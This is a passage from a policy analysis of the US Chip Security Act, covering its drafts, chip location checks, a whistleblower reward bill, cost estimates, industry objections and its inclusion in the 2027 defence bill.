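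The August draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), mostly tidied the language but was still unfinished. In a note left in the text, the drafters asked what record BIS was supposed to keep, and one report was due a year before the assessment it was meant to describe.

The committee approved its substitute by 42 votes to 0, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The substitute changed what would be verified from a chip's location to whether the chip had been diverted to a destination of concern. That gave up some information about where chips go within the permitted countries, but it suits pings, which can rule out China without giving an exact address. The committee also added the stronger reporting trigger but made better mechanisms optional, and Rehman calculates that they might not arrive until four years after the act becomes law.

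The June amendment then put the initial assessment before the requirement, so the department gets evidence and public comments before it writes a rule. This is a fair response to the complaint that tracking is untested. But chips must have a mechanism only "to the extent consistent with" the department's own recommendations. The danger is that a secretary who disliked location checks could recommend attestations for most buyers, write a rule to match, and still comply with the act.

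But the June text makes the act's requirements harder to waive. Under the 2025 drafts, the secretary could waive them with seven days' notice to Congress, after issuing a rule to control competing foreign chips and deciding that it had not solved the problem. Under the June text, the secretary would have to consult three other departments, give Congress 30 days' notice, and find that the mechanisms burden US competitiveness, conflict with national security, and face foreign competition that existing powers cannot deal with.

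The six-month delay would also allow more smuggling. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, about 240,000 more H100e would reach China in the 185 days between the old deadline and the new one. The act would not have stopped all of it, so this is an upper limit on the extra smuggling caused by the delay.

### Paying whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report chip smuggling to BIS. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. As introduced, it would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fine that results from their information. It would also protect them from retaliation.

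The percentages match those in the whistleblower programme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run since 2010. People who volunteer original information about securities law violations receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

Rewards for reporting chip smuggling could, in theory, be just as large. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of servers. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, so a whistleblower's share of the maximum penalty would be between $102 million and $306 million.

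The SEC, however, often fines banks and listed companies, which can pay. A chip smuggler may be a shell company with virtually no assets, such as Hao Global. If BIS, like the SEC, paid only a percentage of what it collected in each case, someone who exposed a shell company might get nothing. A guaranteed minimum reward would make reporting one more worthwhile, and BIS could fund it from the much larger fines it collects from established companies.

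The programme would probably work best against sellers. An employee at a large server maker who saw managers ignore warnings about a customer would be reporting a company able to pay a substantial fine. BIS has not publicised any large penalty for failing to vet a buyer of AI chips. Such a case would need evidence of what the managers knew, which an insider could provide.

Many potential informants live in Southeast Asia or China, where American protections against retaliation would do little to help them. A warehouse worker in Bangkok would need anonymity more than the right to sue his employer. The rewards might still attract such workers, who earn far less from smuggling than the brokers do.

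Whistleblowers would complement location checks. If a chip stopped replying, BIS would know that something might be wrong, and someone who had helped to pack the servers could tell the agency where they went.

### What would the Chip Security Act cost?

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more employees at $240,000 each, or $2.4 million a year. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

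CBO's estimate is probably too low if BIS chooses location checks and follows up when chips fail them. Among a million exported chips, nearly 90 a week might stop responding just because they broke. BIS has also budgeted almost $485,000 for each new enforcement employee, about twice CBO's figure. But even a cost several times CBO's estimate would be small compared with the $235 million that BIS received for 2026.

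CBO also found that the cost to private companies would be below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a mandate counts as expensive. This finding covers only the cost of giving BIS information, not the cost of the security mechanisms themselves. CBO treats the mechanisms as conditions for getting a licence, and it does not count such conditions as mandates because no company is entitled to a licence.

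That reasoning was also doubtful in May 2026, when most sales to the main transit countries needed no licence and a security mechanism would have been a new obligation for sellers. Since the November rule, most of those sales have needed a licence.

The direct costs still look modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year. The three or so officers needed to inspect Southeast Asia's large buyers would cost around $1.5 million. Chip owners would also have costs, but even a fairly expensive check would be affordable on a server that sells for $250,000.

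### Would it hurt American exports?

The more serious economic objection is that foreign customers might buy less. Nvidia's data centre sales were running at about $430 billion a year in 2026, so losing even 0.1% would cost $430 million, over 30 times the highest estimate for running the landmarks. The strength of this objection depends on how customers would react, and for now they would struggle to find another supplier with enough chips.

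Opponents have made this case mainly in the fight over the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving chip measures out of the bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. But the industry is divided, and an industry letter in June 2026 supported the Chip Security Act.

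The text also offers buyers less than supporters suggest when they argue that location checks would lead to looser controls and more exports. The 2025 drafts encouraged the department to speed up licences for chips with better mechanisms. The June amendment drops that provision and only asks the department to recommend ways to loosen the controls. CBO expects the act to lead BIS to deny more licences. Restoring the provision on faster licences would make the supporters' argument much more convincing.

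Chip companies would also lose some sales if smuggling stopped. At $31,000 each, the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 would have brought in about $8.7 billion. As long as demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell most of those chips to other buyers. If demand fell, it would lose revenue, but protecting illegal sales is not a good reason to oppose the act.

Nvidia has itself weakened the case against tracking. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional location software, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia evidently thinks that these customers will accept the requirement, or that it is worth losing a few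 of them.

A company policy still cannot replace a law, because Nvidia could drop the policy when Congress loses interest, and it does not bind AMD. The policy also needs to cover companies that buy Nvidia chips from server makers, as Company-1 allegedly did.

The Chinese government objects for different reasons. After reports that Congress would add three chip bills to the defence bill, an embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This objection is weak against the Chip Security Act, which would not ban any sale to China that is legal today, but it is stronger against the other two bills.

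### The annual defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal year 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

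The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control bills that leaders in both chambers agreed to include. It is mainly about checking where chips go after they are sold, while the other two would restrict sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML.

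The last approval came from Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, says it was the first time he had signalled support for the measures. At a hearing that day, Jensen Huang told him, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang's admission makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that the law is unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the law would work.

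Under both 2026 versions of the Chip Security Act, the department could accept audits or attestations for some chips, and those chips might never report their location to anyone. The 2025 drafts would have required location verification. Lawmakers' summaries don't always mention the alternatives. Faisal reports that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, summed up part of the package by saying that every exported chip should carry a tag showing where it ends up. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act* quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs that House committee, as saying that the act would "require location verification".

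As of December 4, Bloomberg expected the final defence text within days. The leaders' agreement makes the Chip Security Act likely, but not certain, to become law. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it and asked whether he was now in favour.

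Even if the Chip Security Act stays in, its effect will depend on which version the negotiators used. A key difference is the duty to report chips that fail a check, which the final rule "includes" in the March version but only "may include" in the June version.
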